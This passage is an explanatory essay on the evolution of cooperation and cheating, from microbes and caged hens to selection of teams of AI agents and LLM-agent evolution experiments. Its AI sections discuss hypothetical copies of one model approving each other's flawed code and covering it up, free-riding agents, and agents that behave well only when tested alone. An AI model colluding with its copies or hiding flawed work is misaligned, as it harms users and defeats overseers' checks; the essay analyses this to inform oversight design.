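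Whether producers benefit from outgrowing cheats depends on the scale of competition. Suppose a tube of producers grows to 200 million cells and a tube of cheats to 100 million. If the experimenter pools them, producers make up two thirds of the next round. If the experimenter takes the same number of cells from each tube, producers remain at half, so their extra growth gives them no advantage.

The team was testing an extension of Hamilton's rule. In a simple model of this kind, the share of its resources that a cell should evolve to spend on cooperation is

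$$\frac{r(1-a)}{1-ar}$$

where *r* is relatedness and *a* is the proportion of competition that is local. At *r* = 0.75, the share is 0.75 when all competition is global, 0.60 when half is local, and 0.23 when 90 percent is local. At *r* = 0.25, the corresponding shares are 0.25, 0.14 and 0.03. When all competition is local, the share is zero at either level of relatedness, because any extra offspring a cell gives its relatives displace the offspring of other relatives.

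*Repression of competition favours cooperation* (Kümmerli, van den Berg and colleagues, 2010) reports further evidence from bacteria that make siderophores, iron-binding molecules that neighbouring cells can also use. Siderophore production did better when the researchers suppressed competition within groups. A company that runs teams of AI agents sets the scale of competition when it decides which agents to keep. If it keeps the top scorer from every team, an agent can gain by withholding help from its teammates. If it instead compares results across all teams, withholding help can also count against the agent, because it lowers its team's results.

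A species' life cycle can separate cooperators from cheats too. The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* usually lives as single cells, but starving cells gather into a body in which some die to form a stalk and the rest become spores at the top. Washington University in St. Louis' *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds* (2011) describes experiments by Joan Strassmann and David Queller on what keeps cheats apart from cooperators. Cheats thrive when many lineages mix in one body. When each body descends from a single cell, cheats mostly end up with other cheats and have no cooperators to exploit, except for new cheats that arise by mutation among cooperators.

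A team consisting only of copies of one AI model resembles a body descended from one cell. If the model tends to shirk, this mostly hurts its own copies, and the team does badly against others. Selection should therefore favor models whose copies help one another, as Hendrycks also expects.

### Why cheats and cooperators often coexist

Baker's yeast can feed on table sugar by releasing an enzyme, invertase, that splits it into simpler sugars. *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* explains that a cell captures only about 1 percent of the sugar it splits, and the rest drifts to its neighbors. Gore and colleagues (2009) made cheats that produce no invertase and grew them with normal yeast. In most cases the two types settled into a stable mix.

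Producers that keep only 1 percent of their sugar can still outgrow cheats when producers are rare, because extra sugar helps a cell more when it has little. Suppose each producer makes 100 units of sugar, keeps 1, and loses 99 to a pool that all cells share equally. Growth equals the square root of the sugar a cell receives, and making the enzyme lowers growth by 0.1. When one cell in a hundred is a producer, producers grow at 1.31 and cheats at 0.99. When half are producers, cheats grow slightly faster, at 7.04 compared with 7.01. The two types grow equally fast when about a quarter of the cells are producers.

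This is *frequency dependence*, in which a type's fitness depends on how common it is. Each type does better when it is rare, so the mix returns to the same point after a disturbance. But that point is very sensitive to how much producers keep. If they kept 2 percent here, they would outgrow cheats at every frequency, and cheats would die out.

In *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation*, cooperation spread in yeast as cooperators kept more of a shared resource for themselves. Brockhurst, Buckling and colleagues (2008) found in *Resource supply and the evolution of public-goods cooperation in bacteria* that cooperators became more common when resources were more plentiful, because producing the shared good was then less of a burden.

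Cooperators and cheats can also coexist in soil. Luján, Gómez and Buckling (2015), in *Siderophore cooperation of the bacterium Pseudomonas fluorescens in soil*, grew producers and non-producers of siderophores in compost. Non-producers could invade when they were rare, but they couldn't displace the producers. They did better in a shaken mixture of soil and water. Siderophores presumably spread more evenly in the mixture, so soil protects cooperation partly by keeping its benefits close to the cells that produce them.

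A stable mix of cooperators and cheats can still be fragile. Technology Networks' *Cheaters lessen colony survival under stress in yeast experiment* describes an experiment by Sanchez and Gore in which mixed yeast populations persisted in ordinary conditions. When the researchers suddenly diluted the cultures, all the populations of pure cooperators survived, but only one of six mixed populations did. Similarly, a buyer who judged a mixed group of AI agents by its results in an ordinary month could overestimate how well it would cope under stress, because free-riders may do little visible harm until the group needs everyone's contribution.

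Cheats don't always make a group worse off, though. *A Mixture of "Cheats" and "Co-Operators" Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit* (MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues, 2010) showed that yeast populations with some cheats can do better than populations in which every cell makes the enzyme.

### A cheat that became a cooperator

The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* also gathers into multicellular bodies when it starves. A minority of its cells become hardy spores, and many of the others die. Michigan State University's *Cheating Can Pay When You're a Bacterium* (2000) describes how Gregory Velicer, Lee Kroos and Richard Lenski tested mutants that made few spores on their own. Some came from lines that had spent 1,000 generations in liquid culture. When the researchers starved these mutants together with normal bacteria, some mutants made more spores than the normal cells, which supplied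 developmental signals the mutants lacked.

These lines had evolved where making spores was of no use, and nobody had selected them for cheating. Their ability to exploit others became apparent only when they starved in mixed groups. A trait can therefore be harmless in the environment where it evolved but exploitative in another.

Cheats in *Myxococcus* can spread very quickly at first. *Mutation of rpoB Shifts the Nutrient Threshold Triggering Myxococcus Multicellular Development* reports that a cheat making up 1 percent of the starting cells produced about 25 percent of the spores. That raises the ratio of cheats to cooperators 33-fold in one round, and a second round at the same rate would take cheats from 25 to 92 percent. The rate can't last, because cheats depend on signals from normal cells. *Short-range C-signaling restricts cheating behavior during Myxococcus xanthus development*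 (Hoang, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) confirmed this dependence for another mutant, which could cheat only if the mixture contained enough normal cells.

*MyxoEE-2*, an account by Velicer's laboratory, describes how the team tested three different cheats, each starting at 1 percent, over five cycles of growth and starvation. Sometimes cheats and cooperators coexisted for long periods. In other cases the cheats became so common that the population crashed, and the cheats died out while some cooperators survived. According to Live Science's *Starving Bacteria Cooperate to Make 'Superstrain'*, most of the mixed populations in the related 2006 study died out completely.

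In one population, however, a cheat mutated into a new cooperator after a crash. Fiegna, Velicer and colleagues named it Phoenix. It could make spores without help, produced more survivors than either of the original strains, and displaced the original cooperator. Its cheating parent could not exploit it. *Divergence of functional effects among bacterial sRNA paralogs* traces the change to a single letter of DNA. This mutation disabled a small RNA molecule that had been preventing the cheat from developing, and it reversed none of the 14 mutations the cheat had acquired in the laboratory.

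Phoenix shows that a lineage can recover cooperation by a new route, but not that this is likely. In *The path to re-evolve cooperation is constrained in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, Granato and Kümmerli (2017) took cheats that made less siderophore than normal and grew them for about 200 generations in conditions that usually favor cooperation. None of the 720 clones they examined had returned to full cooperation. AI developers can restore cooperation more easily by going back to a saved version, but only if they notice that the lineage has lost it.

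### Resisting and excluding cheats

Cooperators can also evolve resistance to cheats. In *Cheater-resistance is not futile* (2009), Khare and colleagues exposed a population of randomly mutated *Dictyostelium* to a cheat, and mutants that resisted it became more common. They found that a strain could resist the cheat without exploiting others itself. Infection Control Today reports a similar result in *Myxococcus*, where cooperators that evolved alongside a cheat came to suppress it.

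The cheats in both experiments were at a disadvantage because the researchers did not let them evolve in response. *Concurrent co-evolution of intra-organismal cheaters and resisters*, by Levin, Brock and colleagues, avoided this problem by studying *Dictyostelium* lineages in which cheats and non-cheats had evolved together at very low relatedness. The non-cheats still evolved resistance before cheating could sweep through the population. This is better evidence that non-cheats can keep up with cheats, at least for a while, and it applies most directly to AI agents that regularly deal with one another and can learn which partners exploit them.

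Some cooperators exclude cheats without having to recognize them. *Genetic architecture constrains exploitation of siderophore cooperation in the bacterium Burkholderia cenocepacia* (Sathe, Mathew and colleagues, 2019) describes this for a siderophore called ornibactin. Mutants that can't make ornibactin can't exploit what other cells make, because the genes for making it and for taking it up are linked, and damage to one impairs the other. An engineer could copy this by letting agents draw on a shared store of tested code only through the tool they use to contribute to it. Agents might still contribute worthless code, so the engineer would also have to check quality.

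Selection on other traits can also help or harm cooperators. Morgan, Quigley and colleagues (2012) found in *Selection on non-social traits limits the invasion of social cheats* that cheats may fail to invade while bacteria are adapting to a new environment. Useful mutations are most likely to occur in the more common type, and if that type is the cooperators, cooperation spreads with the mutation. For example, if 95 percent of AI variants cooperate and a breakthrough in coding is equally likely in any of them, it has a 95 percent chance of occurring in a cooperative one.

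More variation can also produce more successful cheats. In *Wider Access to Genotypic Space Facilitates Loss of Cooperation*, Harrison and Buckling (2011) found that cooperation broke down faster in bacteria with an unusually high mutation rate. These bacteria generated more genetic combinations, so a cheat that could persist was more likely to arise.

### Cooperation is more than one trait

Most of these experiments follow a single cooperative behavior, but a recent one followed four and got a less clear-cut result. In *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits*, Kalathera, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) took *Myxococcus* through ten rounds of growing in broth, forming spores, germinating, and preying on other bacteria. Cells benefit from their neighbors' contributions at every stage. After each round, they transferred either 1 percent or 15 percent of the cells to fresh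 broth.

Biologists generally expect a tighter bottleneck to favor cooperation because it discards more of the cheats and leaves the survivors more closely related. The 1 percent transfers did preserve spore formation and also improved growth, but they worsened germination and predation. The 15 percent transfers improved predation and germination but worsened spore formation. In one comparison, all the spores of a clone from the 15 percent lines germinated within four hours, while none from the 1 percent lines did.

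The detailed measurements come from three clones of one population per treatment, and the germination measurements from only one clone per treatment, so the exact pattern may not be general. Even the tighter bottleneck let through about 100,000 cells, whereas a single-cell bottleneck gives the strongest protection against cheats. Still, the trade-offs are a good reason to specify which kind of cooperation selection favors. A rule that stops AI agents from wasting shared computing power might not encourage them to share information, and could even discourage it.

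### How far the comparison with AI holds

The closest parallel to cheating in microbes is free-riding among AI agents that share something valuable, such as computing power, tested code or a common reputation. Whether selection favors the agents that contribute should depend on much the same things as it does in microbes: how much of the benefit contributors keep, whom they compete with, how common free-riders are, and whether contributors can exclude them. The speeds and thresholds won't carry over. Bacteria often become cheats when a mutation breaks a gene, whereas a developer can rewrite an agent's instructions for every copy at once.

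Microbial cooperation is a looser parallel for AI that serves people to its own disadvantage. Microbial cooperators help cells of their own species, and chemistry or location returns part of the benefit to them, whereas in Lo and Zhao's model people have to return it. Bacterial cheats also suffer when they cause a mat to sink or leave a population unable to make spores, but an AI lineage that could do without people would not suffer from harming them.

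These experiments are weak evidence on whether AI systems will fake good behavior, because nothing in them selects cells for looking cooperative. A cheat in a bacterial mat benefits from the polymer its neighbors make without needing to deceive anything.

*Facultative cheats*, which exploit others in mixed groups but cooperate normally among their own kind, come somewhat closer. *Facultative cheater mutants reveal the genetic complexity* describes a screen of mutant *Dictyostelium* which found that mutations in well over 100 genes cause cheating, and that many of the mutants were facultative cheats. Khare and Shaulsky (2010), in *Cheating by Exploitation of Developmental Prestalk Patterning in Dictyostelium discoideum*, found that when one such mutant is mixed with normal cells, more of the normal cells end up in the stalk, where they die, so the mutant gets more than its share of the spores.

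According to *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG*, this mutant and another form normal bodies on their own and have no obvious disadvantage, though other cheating mutations have harmful side effects. *Obligate* cheats, by contrast, are easy to identify because they can't make a stalk on their own. In *Shortened stalks may limit obligate cheater success*, Medina, Larsen and colleagues (2024) found that mixed bodies containing these cheats have shorter stalks and spread their spores less well. They also noted that nobody has found such cheats in nature.

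A biologist who examined each strain separately would reject the obligate cheats but pass many of the facultative ones. Developers who test an AI agent alone, or only with copies of itself, could likewise approve one that exploits unfamiliar agents. The amoeba doesn't change its behavior when tested, so the remedy is simpler than for a system that does. Developers can test the agent in mixed teams and measure its partners' results as well as its own.

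## Selection between groups and what it does to cooperation

Even if cheats outgrow cooperators in every group, cooperation can spread when groups with many cooperators grow fast enough. Biologists have argued for sixty years about how often this happens in nature. It happens readily when a breeder or experimenter decides which groups continue, and a company that runs teams of AI agents is in a similar position.

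### The Price equation with two levels

In 1972 Price extended his equation to populations divided into groups. If the groups start at equal size and descendants match their parents, the average trait changes by

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(W, Z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}[\mathrm{Cov}_g(w, z)]}{\bar{w}}$$

*W* and *Z* are a group's average fitness and average trait value, so the first term is positive when groups with more of the trait grow faster. In the second term, Cov<sub>*g*</sub>(*w*, *z*) is the covariance among the members of one group, and E averages it over the groups.

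In a hypothetical example, two groups have 100 agents each, with 80 cooperators in group A and 20 in group B. All agents benefit from the cooperators in their own group. A non-cooperator has fitness 1 + 2*p*, where *p* is the proportion of cooperators in its group, and a cooperator in the same group has 0.2 less.

| | Group A | Group B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative share before | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
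| Fitness of a cooperator | 2.4 | 1.2 | |
| Fitness of a non-cooperator | 2.6 | 1.4 | |
| Successors of cooperators | 192 | 24 | 216 |
| Successors of non-cooperators | 52 | 112 | 164 |
| Cooperative share after | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

The share of cooperators falls within both groups but rises overall, because group A grows to 244 members and group B only to 136. The covariance between groups is 0.162 and the average covariance within them is −0.032. Dividing both by the average fitness of 1.9 gives a between-group term of +0.085 and a within-group term of −0.017.

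The gain depends on the groups being different. If each had started with 50 cooperators, the between-group term would be zero and the cooperative share would fall to 0.47. The gain is also temporary if the same two groups keep growing. The overall share then peaks at about 0.70 after five rounds and starts to fall, because nearly everyone now belongs to group A, where the cooperative share is still falling. Cooperation lasts only if some process keeps producing groups that differ, such as founding new groups from a few members of old ones.

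The between-group term can also be positive when group membership has no effect on anyone. If cooperators had fitness 1.2 and everyone else 1.0 regardless of their group, group A would still grow faster, and the between-group term would account for 36 percent of the change. Biologists avoid mistaking this for a group effect by using *contextual analysis*, which estimates how an individual's fitness depends on its own trait and, separately, on its group's. A developer whose best team contains the best agents needs the same check before concluding that teamwork explains the result.

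### Hens, quail and beetles

Hens in crowded cages peck and sometimes eat one another. According to *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, the most productive hens also do this the most, so breeding from the best individual layers can reduce the total number of eggs.

Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, bred from the best cages instead. He housed the daughters of each father together and kept or rejected each family as a whole. Between the second and sixth generations, annual mortality fell from 68 to 8.8 percent, about the same as among unselected hens that lived alone. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year. Most of that increase came from hens living longer, since average survival rose from 169 to 348 days while the daily laying rate rose by less than a third.

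The unselected hens lived alone, so they don't show how such hens would have fared in crowded cages. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, provides a better comparison. When Muir's team started from the same stock but selected individual hens, survival got worse.

In the quail experiment, Muir and colleagues bred two lines for weight at 43 days to test how much it matters who shares a cage. They chose parents by the same statistical method in both lines and counted any bird that had died as weighing nothing. Each cage held sixteen birds, which had the same father in one line and different fathers in the other. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per breeding round in the family cages but by only 0.13 grams in the mixed cages, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In the later rounds, fighting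 and cannibalism killed 6.6 percent of the birds in family cages and 8.5 percent in mixed ones.

The team's genetic estimates explain most of the difference. In mixed cages, selection that adds 24.6 units to birds' own growth also favors genes that reduce each cage-mate's growth by 1.2 units. Each bird has fifteen cage-mates, so these losses cancel 18 of the 24.6 units. In a family cage, a bird is often heavy partly because its half-siblings are gentle, and it probably carries some of the same genes. The same estimates imply that selection for weight in these cages adds 2.7 units to each cage-mate's growth.

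Michael Wade's experiments with flour beetles in the 1970s showed that this kind of selection can work even when group members aren't close relatives. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds of selection, populations selected for large numbers averaged 178 beetles, while those selected for small numbers averaged 20. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* adds that Wade formed the groups at random, and that selecting individual beetles had no such effect. Flour beetles eat one another's eggs, so the size of a population depends on how its members treat each other as well as on how many eggs they lay.

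ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* describes a review by Charles Goodnight that found selection between groups had worked in every laboratory experiment. That is good evidence that groups respond to selection, but it doesn't show how often group selection happens in nature. According to Muir and colleagues, group selection works best when groups are small and closely related, exchange few members, and die out completely when they fail. Those conditions may be rare in the wild, but a developer can arrange all of them for AI agents.

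### Bacterial groups with a life cycle

Muir's cages and Wade's beetle populations were groups because people kept them apart. In *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity* (2014), Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues studied how a group could begin to reproduce as a unit, using the bacteria whose floating mats collapse when cheats that make no glue take over.

In one treatment, mats reproduced through the cheats. After six days, the team collected cheats from each intact mat and grew them for three days, during which some had to mutate back into mat-formers. A single mat-former then founded the next mat. In the other treatment, the team discarded the cheats and used mat-formers throughout. Each treatment had fifteen populations of eight lines. A line failed if its mat collapsed or the next cell type never appeared, and the team replaced it with a copy of a surviving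 line from the same population.

After ten cycles, the lines in both treatments left more descendant mats than their ancestors had. Where the team had discarded cheats, the cells had also improved, which was enough to explain the increase. Where cheats founded each new cycle, mats contained fewer cells than before, but the lines produced the next cell type sooner and more reliably. In one of these lines, a mutation that raised the mutation rate made a short run of a single DNA letter prone to gain or lose a letter, which turned mat formation off or on. This genetic switch spread to all eight lines in its population.

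The cheats had come to play a role something like that of eggs in the mat's reproduction. Whether a trait harms a group can therefore depend on how the group reproduces, which the experimenters had determined in this case. *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages* describes how natural surroundings could also determine this, for example if reeds in a pond kept mats apart.

The team concluded that the success of groups had become "decoupled" from that of their cells. Three of the experimenters later helped write Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022), *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, which argues that such decoupling can't happen. The experiment had measured the success of cells during the growth of one mat, but the success of groups over a full cycle. Suppose one type of cell produces 100 cells per mat and half its mats complete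 the cycle, while another produces 80 cells per mat and 90 percent of its mats complete it. The first type grows better within a mat, but over the full cycle the second has an expected 72 surviving cells per mat compared with 50, so its cells and its groups both do better.

The correction matters for AI agents too. An agent that spends time documenting its work may complete fewer tasks each day than its teammates. But if its documentation leads the company to keep using the team for another year, the agent can still leave more successors than a faster agent on a team the company drops.

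### One process or two

*Ronald Fisher and group selection* recounts that before the mid-1960s, biologists often explained behavior, such as animals having fewer young when food might run short, by its benefit to the group. George Williams's *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) persuaded most of them to look for benefits to individuals and their genes instead. Kin selection then became the standard explanation for altruism.

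The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson revived group selection in *Unto Others* (1998). They objected to averaging each type's fitness over all groups, because the average can make altruists look like the fitter individuals even when they do worse than their neighbors in every group, and it hides the competition between groups. The biologists Stuart West, Ashleigh Griffin and Andy Gardner replied that kin selection explains every case that group selection does, with easier mathematics and less confusion.

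In the example of the two groups, the approaches give identical answers. The average cooperator belongs to a group in which 68 percent cooperate, and the average non-cooperator to one in which 32 percent do. The difference, 0.36, is the relatedness *r* in its general sense, which doesn't require common ancestry. With *b* = 2, *c* = 0.2 and a variance of 0.25 in the trait across the whole population, the kin-selection calculation is

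$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{0.25\,(rb - c)}{\bar{w}} = \frac{0.25\,(0.36 \times 2 - 0.2)}{1.9} = 0.068$$

That equals the sum of the between-group and within-group terms. Counting successors could not show that one account was right and the other wrong.

The philosopher Samir Okasha accepts that the two descriptions are usually equivalent in this way and has urged the two sides to stop fighting, but he argues that one may describe the causes better in a particular case. In *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006), he explains that a group's fitness can mean either how many members it produces or how many new groups it founds. The two-group example uses the first meaning. Group selection is a more natural description of Hammerschmidt's bacteria, where whole lines failed and others replaced them.

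*Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* classes the quail experiment as kin selection but notes that the literature uses the term inconsistently. Thinking in terms of kin selection helps a developer see the effects of changing which AI agents work together, while group selection is more helpful for seeing the effects of changing what gets scored.

### What a developer scores

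One running copy of a model, or *instance*, may work in a team of agents, belong to a lineage, and earn money for a firm that competes in a sector. Selection can act at each of these levels, and it can favor a behavior at one level while acting against it at another.

In hypothetical teams of five coding agents, an ordinary agent finishes ten tasks a day. A helper finishes only eight because it reviews its teammates' work, which lets each of them finish one more.

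| Helpers in the team | Score of a helper | Score of a non-helper | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | 50 |
| 1 | 8 | 11 | 52 |
| 4 | 11 | 14 | 58 |
| 5 | 12 | – | 60 |

In every mixed team, a non-helper outscores each helper by three tasks. If the developer copies the agents with the highest individual scores, helpers disappear and every team ends up finishing 50 tasks. If the developer instead copies the teams with the highest totals, the all-helper teams win, and every team can eventually finish 60 tasks with agents of the same ability.

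Team scoring also has weaknesses. A team of four helpers and a free-rider scores 58, which is enough to beat most other teams, so the free-rider gets copied along with the helpers. Selection between teams is also less effective when the teams are large and mixed, because they differ less from one another. If half of all agents are helpers and teams form at random, the share of helpers varies with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points among teams of five, but only 7 among teams of fifty. The quail results suggest combining individual and group scores. Muir and colleagues calculate that breeders who house half-siblings together get nearly the full benefit of group selection by giving the group's performance only 20 percent of the weight, while those who house unrelated birds together need to give it about 80 percent.

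A team score also rewards any cooperation that raises the score, whatever its purpose. If a client pays for every finished task and can't check the work, a team whose reviewers approve bad code will outscore one whose reviewers reject it. Muir's method improved hens' lives because a cage's egg output depended on the hens' survival, and it would have helped them much less otherwise.

Selection between groups becomes harder to arrange at higher levels. A firm's careful testing may prevent an accident that would lead governments to shut down the whole AI sector, but a careless rival benefits equally. Selection between sectors could favor such care only if there were several separate sectors and the careless ones failed. National AI industries are partly separate, but they share customers, research and many of the consequences of a disaster. Competition between sectors will not penalize careless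 firms, so regulators have to do it directly.

### Copies of one model

The simplest way to keep free-riders out of helpful teams is to build each team from copies of one agent. A lineage of helpers then finishes 60 tasks per team, a lineage of non-helpers finishes 50, and neither can exploit the other. Between perfect copies, Hamilton's rule reduces to *b* > *c*.

That inequality leaves out the people a team serves. Suppose one copy writes a flawed program and another reviews it. Approving the program raises the writer's fitness by 5 units, lowers the reviewer's by 1 because someone might notice, and harms the users by 20. Selection on the lineage favors approval because 5 is more than 1, regardless of the users' loss. If the reviewer comes from an unrelated lineage, *r* is zero and selection favors rejecting the program, unless the two lineages meet often enough to trade favors. Hendrycks's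 warning that kin selection would make AI systems favor each other therefore applies most strongly when copies of one model check each other's work.

People can also use the copies' shared fate to deter cover-ups. Suppose people discover one cover-up in ten, and the developer responds by withdrawing the whole model, a loss of 100 units. The expected loss to the lineage is then 10 units per cover-up, so approving the flawed program is a net loss even between perfect copies. This works only if people detect some cover-ups and are willing to withdraw a model that many customers depend on.

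In selection, relatedness depends on how similar a partner is compared with the average competitor, so two agents with the same parameters aren't necessarily relatives. If every agent in a market runs the same model, helping another copy gives the helper's type no advantage over its rivals. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, where only the system prompts differed, an agent's relatives were those with similar prompts. Favoritism among copies of a model would be most likely to evolve when several models compete and each model's success depends on how its copies perform together. Hamilton's rule predicts what selection would favor under those conditions, but it is not evidence that today's models already favor their copies.

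### Humans and AI as one individual

If selection favors what is good for the group, people might be safer inside it. Rainey and Hochberg (2025) argue in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* that humans and AI could become so interdependent that they form an *evolutionary individual*, a unit that selection acts on as a whole. Complex cells became evolutionary individuals after one microbe came to live inside another, and multicellular organisms did when cells stopped reproducing independently.

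Rainey and Hochberg imagine a future in which humans would supply reproduction and energy while AI handled information. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, lists as early signs AI's influence on people's choice of partners and careers, the feedback between human behavior and AI training, and growing reliance on AI for memory and decisions.

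*When does a tool become part of an individual?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, explains that humans and AI that depend on each other would form a new individual only if their combinations varied, reproduced and passed on their organization. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) proposed meeting these conditions simply by giving each child a device with algorithms copied from the parents' devices. Family partnerships with AI that led to more surviving children would then spread.

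Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, considers this inherited AI the clearest candidate for a new individual, and compares it with two other routes. AI could remain a lasting infrastructure that doesn't reproduce. It would change which people have more children, but selection would have no lineage of combined individuals to act on. Or AI systems could reproduce independently and become tied to people, as symbiotic species do, with the conflicts of interest that symbiosis involves.

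AI today is far from being inherited. A few companies supply the same models to hundreds of millions of people, so the AI part of these partnerships varies little between families. The companies also replace their models every few months, so a child would outlive its parents' system by decades.

Even if families did pass on their own AI systems, selection among the systems would act much faster than selection between families. With a new AI generation every three months, about a hundred AI generations would pass in one human generation. Suppose some systems have a trait that helps their human partners but makes the systems 1 percent less likely to be copied. After a hundred rounds of copying, the ratio of systems with the trait to systems without it would fall to 37 percent of its starting value, before selection between families had acted at all. The partnership would need some way to stop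 the AI systems from evolving on their own, just as an animal's body has to restrain cancer.

Businesses could meet the conditions much sooner. They compete and differ, but Rainey notes they don't ordinarily reproduce. That could change if a firm encoded its routines, knowledge and decision-making in an AI system that someone could copy into a new firm with new staff. The new firm would resemble its parent, and competition would favor the combinations of business and AI that left the most descendants. This seems the most plausible version of the idea, since franchises already copy much of a business and an AI system could copy more of it within days. Rainey expects such firms to select, train and keep people according to how well they comply with the AI's routines.

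Rainey and Hochberg don't present a merger as necessarily bad. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology quotes Hochberg as calling it "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because earlier transitions also reduced the parts' autonomy and produced more stable forms of life. Shi (2026) adds in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that the merged individual wouldn't necessarily have a single mind.

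Rainey's 2026 article is more worrying. Of the two microbes that formed the complex cell, one became the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that humans would get the controlling role just because they built the AI. A group's stability is also a poor measure of how its members fare. A firm that could easily replace exhausted employees might outcompete one that looked after them, so belonging to the group would protect people only to the extent that its success depended on their wellbeing.

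## Experiments that put language-model agents under selection

Two early experiments put language-model agents under selection by treating a short description of each agent's personality as its gene. In *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior* (2023), agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. The descriptions of higher-scoring agents were copied more often, and a language model reworded some copies to be slightly more cooperative or more selfish. *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (2024) reports that the outcome after 40 rounds of a similar process depended on which personalities were in the starting pool.

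### An arithmetic market with a control

Pilgrim and colleagues ran the best controlled of these experiments, a market of twenty agents. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer it submitted. One version fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. Another had no fine for mistakes but charged one unit per token (the word fragments a model writes in). When an agent went bankrupt, its replacement got a reworded copy of the prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. Nobody told the agents these rules or whether their answers were right, so they couldn't have planned for the rules.

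Each version ran ten times, for 25 rounds each time. Fines for mistakes raised average accuracy from 37 to 94 percent. Charges for tokens cut the average answer from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell to 10 percent. By the last rounds, prompts in the accuracy market included instructions to work step by step and double-check, while one in the token market began "You are a silent calculator".

Selection was so strong because of the rules. An agent in the accuracy market had to get 80 percent of its answers right to break even. At the starting accuracy of 37 percent, it lost 215 units a round on average, so it lasted about five rounds. In the token market, an agent broke even only if it used 100 tokens or fewer.

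Rewording could have changed the prompts even without selection. A language model asked to vary a prompt may tend to add advice about being careful, which would raise accuracy whatever the market rewarded. To measure this *mutation bias*, the team ran a neutral condition with no payments or bankruptcies. Each round, they removed two agents at random and replaced them with reworded copies of randomly chosen agents. Because both removal and copying were random, the expected covariance between a trait and fitness in the Price equation is zero, so any consistent change must come from transmission.

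If the neutral condition's rise in accuracy from 38 to 67 percent wasn't chance, the apparent size of each market's effect depends on whether it is compared with its own starting point or with the neutral condition. From its starting point, accuracy rose 57 points in the accuracy market and fell 27 in the token market. Compared with the neutral condition's final round, it ended 27 points higher in the accuracy market and 57 lower in the token market. Both differences from the neutral condition were statistically significant, so selection affected accuracy in both markets. But answers in the accuracy market were not significantly longer than in the neutral condition, so rewording alone might explain why they got longer. The neutral condition replaced agents more than twice as often as the accuracy market did, so it probably overstates how much rewording contributed in the accuracy market.

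Selection for short answers in the token market also lowered accuracy, because agents that used fewer tokens tended to be less accurate. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. It was 0.78 in the neutral condition, where no market rewarded either trait, so the link came from the model rather than the markets. A model that could calculate accurately without writing anything down might not show this link. The team tested only Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its extended reasoning switched off.

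Pilgrim and colleagues compare the inaccurate agents to the selfish ones Hendrycks describes, but no agent in the experiment was pursuing an interest of its own. The agents also didn't deceive customers, because the simulation had no customers who could form a false belief. The experiment is good evidence that market selection can produce bad work no one asked for, but it doesn't show that selection favors lying.

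### Generosity and retaliation in games

Vallinder and Hughes, in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), recognized that mutation bias was a problem in their experiment but had no neutral condition to measure it. In their donor game, twelve agents began with ten units each. In each of twelve rounds, donors decided how much to give a partner, who received double. Donors saw how generous the partner had recently been and how its earlier partners had behaved, but never met the same agent twice. The six richest agents then survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each run lasted ten generations, and each model had five runs.

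Cooperation developed in only three of the five Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs. First-generation agents in those runs gave away an average of 50 to 54 percent of their resources, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the other two. This suggests that cooperation develops only when initial giving is above some threshold, though five runs are too few to establish that.

New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous, so some of the difference between the models may come from how they rewrite advice. Selection probably contributed too, since it favored more generous agents in six generations of the best Claude run but only two of the best GPT-4o run.

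Vallinder and Hughes also let donors spend some of their own wealth to destroy twice as much of a partner's. This option made the Claude groups richer on average but the Gemini 1.5 Flash groups poorer, because Gemini agents punished their partners in 14 percent of encounters. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) analyzes when public gossip can sustain generosity among agents that care only about their own payoffs.

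*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) tested newer models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Four models each wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies under three styles of prompt, giving twelve sets of strategies. For each set, a simulation started with twelve agents, each with one of the three attitudes. It repeatedly copied an agent, favoring those with high scores, and replaced another agent with the copy until only one attitude remained. If scores made no difference, each attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share. The table gives the share of runs in which aggression took over, averaged across the twelve sets.

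| Aggressive agents at the start | Expected by chance | Moves always as intended | One move in ten reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | 33% | 13% | 29% |
| 8 of 12 | 67% | 42% | 65% |

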